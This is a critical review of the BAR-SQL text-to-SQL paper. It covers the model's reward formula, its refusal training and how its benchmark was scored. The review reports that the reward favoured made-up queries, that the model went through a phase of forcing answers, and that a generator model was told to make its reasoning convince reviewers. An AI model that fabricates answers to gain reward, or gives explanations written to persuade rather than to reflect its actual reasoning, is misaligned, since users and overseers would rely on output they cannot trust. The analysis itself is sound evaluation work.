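*Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (Tian, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) describes BAR-SQL, a model that decides whether to answer a question without using a separate detector. The researchers work mainly at Li Auto, a Chinese car maker, and the model answers questions about sales. It has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a company can run it cheaply on its own machines.

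The team generated about 20,000 training examples in eight categories. Half call for SQL, and the others call for a refusal or a question to the user. In some refusal examples, a column has been deleted, as in TriageSQL. In others, the user asks for a measure that nobody has defined, such as "high-intent leads". The model must ask the user about vague requests and about filters that company rules require. In one of the SQL categories, columns are moved from one table to another, which works somewhat like TriageSQL's control.

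Training has two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that contain some reasoning followed by a query, a question or a refusal.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 responses to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

A larger model wrote the reasoning in the examples to lead to a correct response it had already been given, and some of its instructions were to convince reviewers that the reasoning was genuine. A fluent explanation from BAR-SQL is therefore weak evidence of why it declined.

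### How the reward treats a refusal

The score in the second stage is

reward = 1.5 × accuracy + 1.0 × format + 0.9 × grammar + 0.8 × length.

Format is 1 if the response separates its reasoning from its answer. Length is 0 for normal responses and falls to −1 for overlong ones. The other two parts depend on the kind of response:

- **Queries** get an accuracy of 1 if they return the gold result. Otherwise they get partial credit for resembling the gold query and its result. Grammar is 1 if the database accepts the SQL.
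- **Refusals and questions to the user** get an accuracy based on how similar they are to a reference text, and 0 if the similarity is below 0.90. Grammar is 1 if the reference is also text.

These formulas give the following totals for responses of normal length:

| Correct response | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Writes a right query | 3.4 |
| Query | Writes a valid query that earns half the accuracy credit | 2.65 |
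| Query | Refuses | 1.0 |
| Refusal | Refuses in the reference wording | 3.4 |
| Refusal | Refuses in very different words | 1.9 |
| Refusal | Writes a valid query | 1.9 |

Tian and colleagues describe the reward as penalizing made-up SQL, but the penalty is mild. When a question is answerable, a wrong query gets a higher reward than a refusal, though a hospital would want the opposite. When a question is unanswerable, a sensible refusal in unusual words gets no more reward than a made-up query.

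Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and suppose the model would write a correct query if it were answerable. The average reward is 3.4 − 1.5u for a query and 1 + 2.4u for a refusal, so refusing has the higher reward only when u is above about 62%. Under TrustSQL's score, the threshold is 50% with no penalty and 8.3% with a penalty of 10. BAR-SQL's training therefore favors guessing in doubtful cases. Tian and colleagues saw the model go through a phase of forcing answers before it learned to refuse. For example, it treated a customer number as a count of business opportunities.

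### Ent-SQL-Bench and the 91.48%

To test the model, the team set aside 1,262 of their generated examples as Ent-SQL-Bench. About half require SQL, and the team scored those by execution accuracy. For the rest, GPT-4o compared each response with the reference three times, and the team took the majority verdict.

| Category | BAR-SQL | After the first stage only | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
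| Standard query | 90.8% | 62.3% | 60.6% | 46.5% |
| Query with several steps | 81.7% | 63.7% | 69.7% | 67.6% |
| Repairing a faulty query | 93.8% | 83.3% | 69.8% | 80.2% |
| Columns moved to another table | 93.2% | 78.0% | 44.1% | 35.6% |
| Vague request | 94.5% | 68.8% | 16.1% | 5.6% |
| Missing required filter | 92.4% | 55.8% | 17.8% | 48.2% |
| Missing column | 93.3% | 42.4% | 18.6% | 13.8% |
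| Undefined measure | 92.3% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Average | 91.48% | 67.55% | 48.02% | 46.01% |

The reported 91.48% is the unweighted average of the eight categories. The most convincing result is that reinforcement learning more than doubled the score on questions about missing columns. Although the reward has flaws, the model learned to decline these questions by training with it.

BAR-SQL's lead over Claude and GPT-5 is much harder to interpret, because the test examples came from the same generator as its training data, with the same company rules and sometimes the same fixed sentence as the correct refusal. The general models, which date from 2025, received the schema, the rules and a warning that some questions might be ambiguous or outside the database, but they had not been trained on Li Auto's conventions. A fairer comparison would use questions from real employees or another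 company's database.

Average accuracy also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes remain. Assuming the eight categories are equally large, BAR-SQL's RS(10) would be about 91 if none of its errors were wrong queries, but about 6 if all of them were, far below the 50 points for declining every question. The published scores don't separate wrong queries from false refusals and badly worded replies, so a company can't tell where in that range the model falls.
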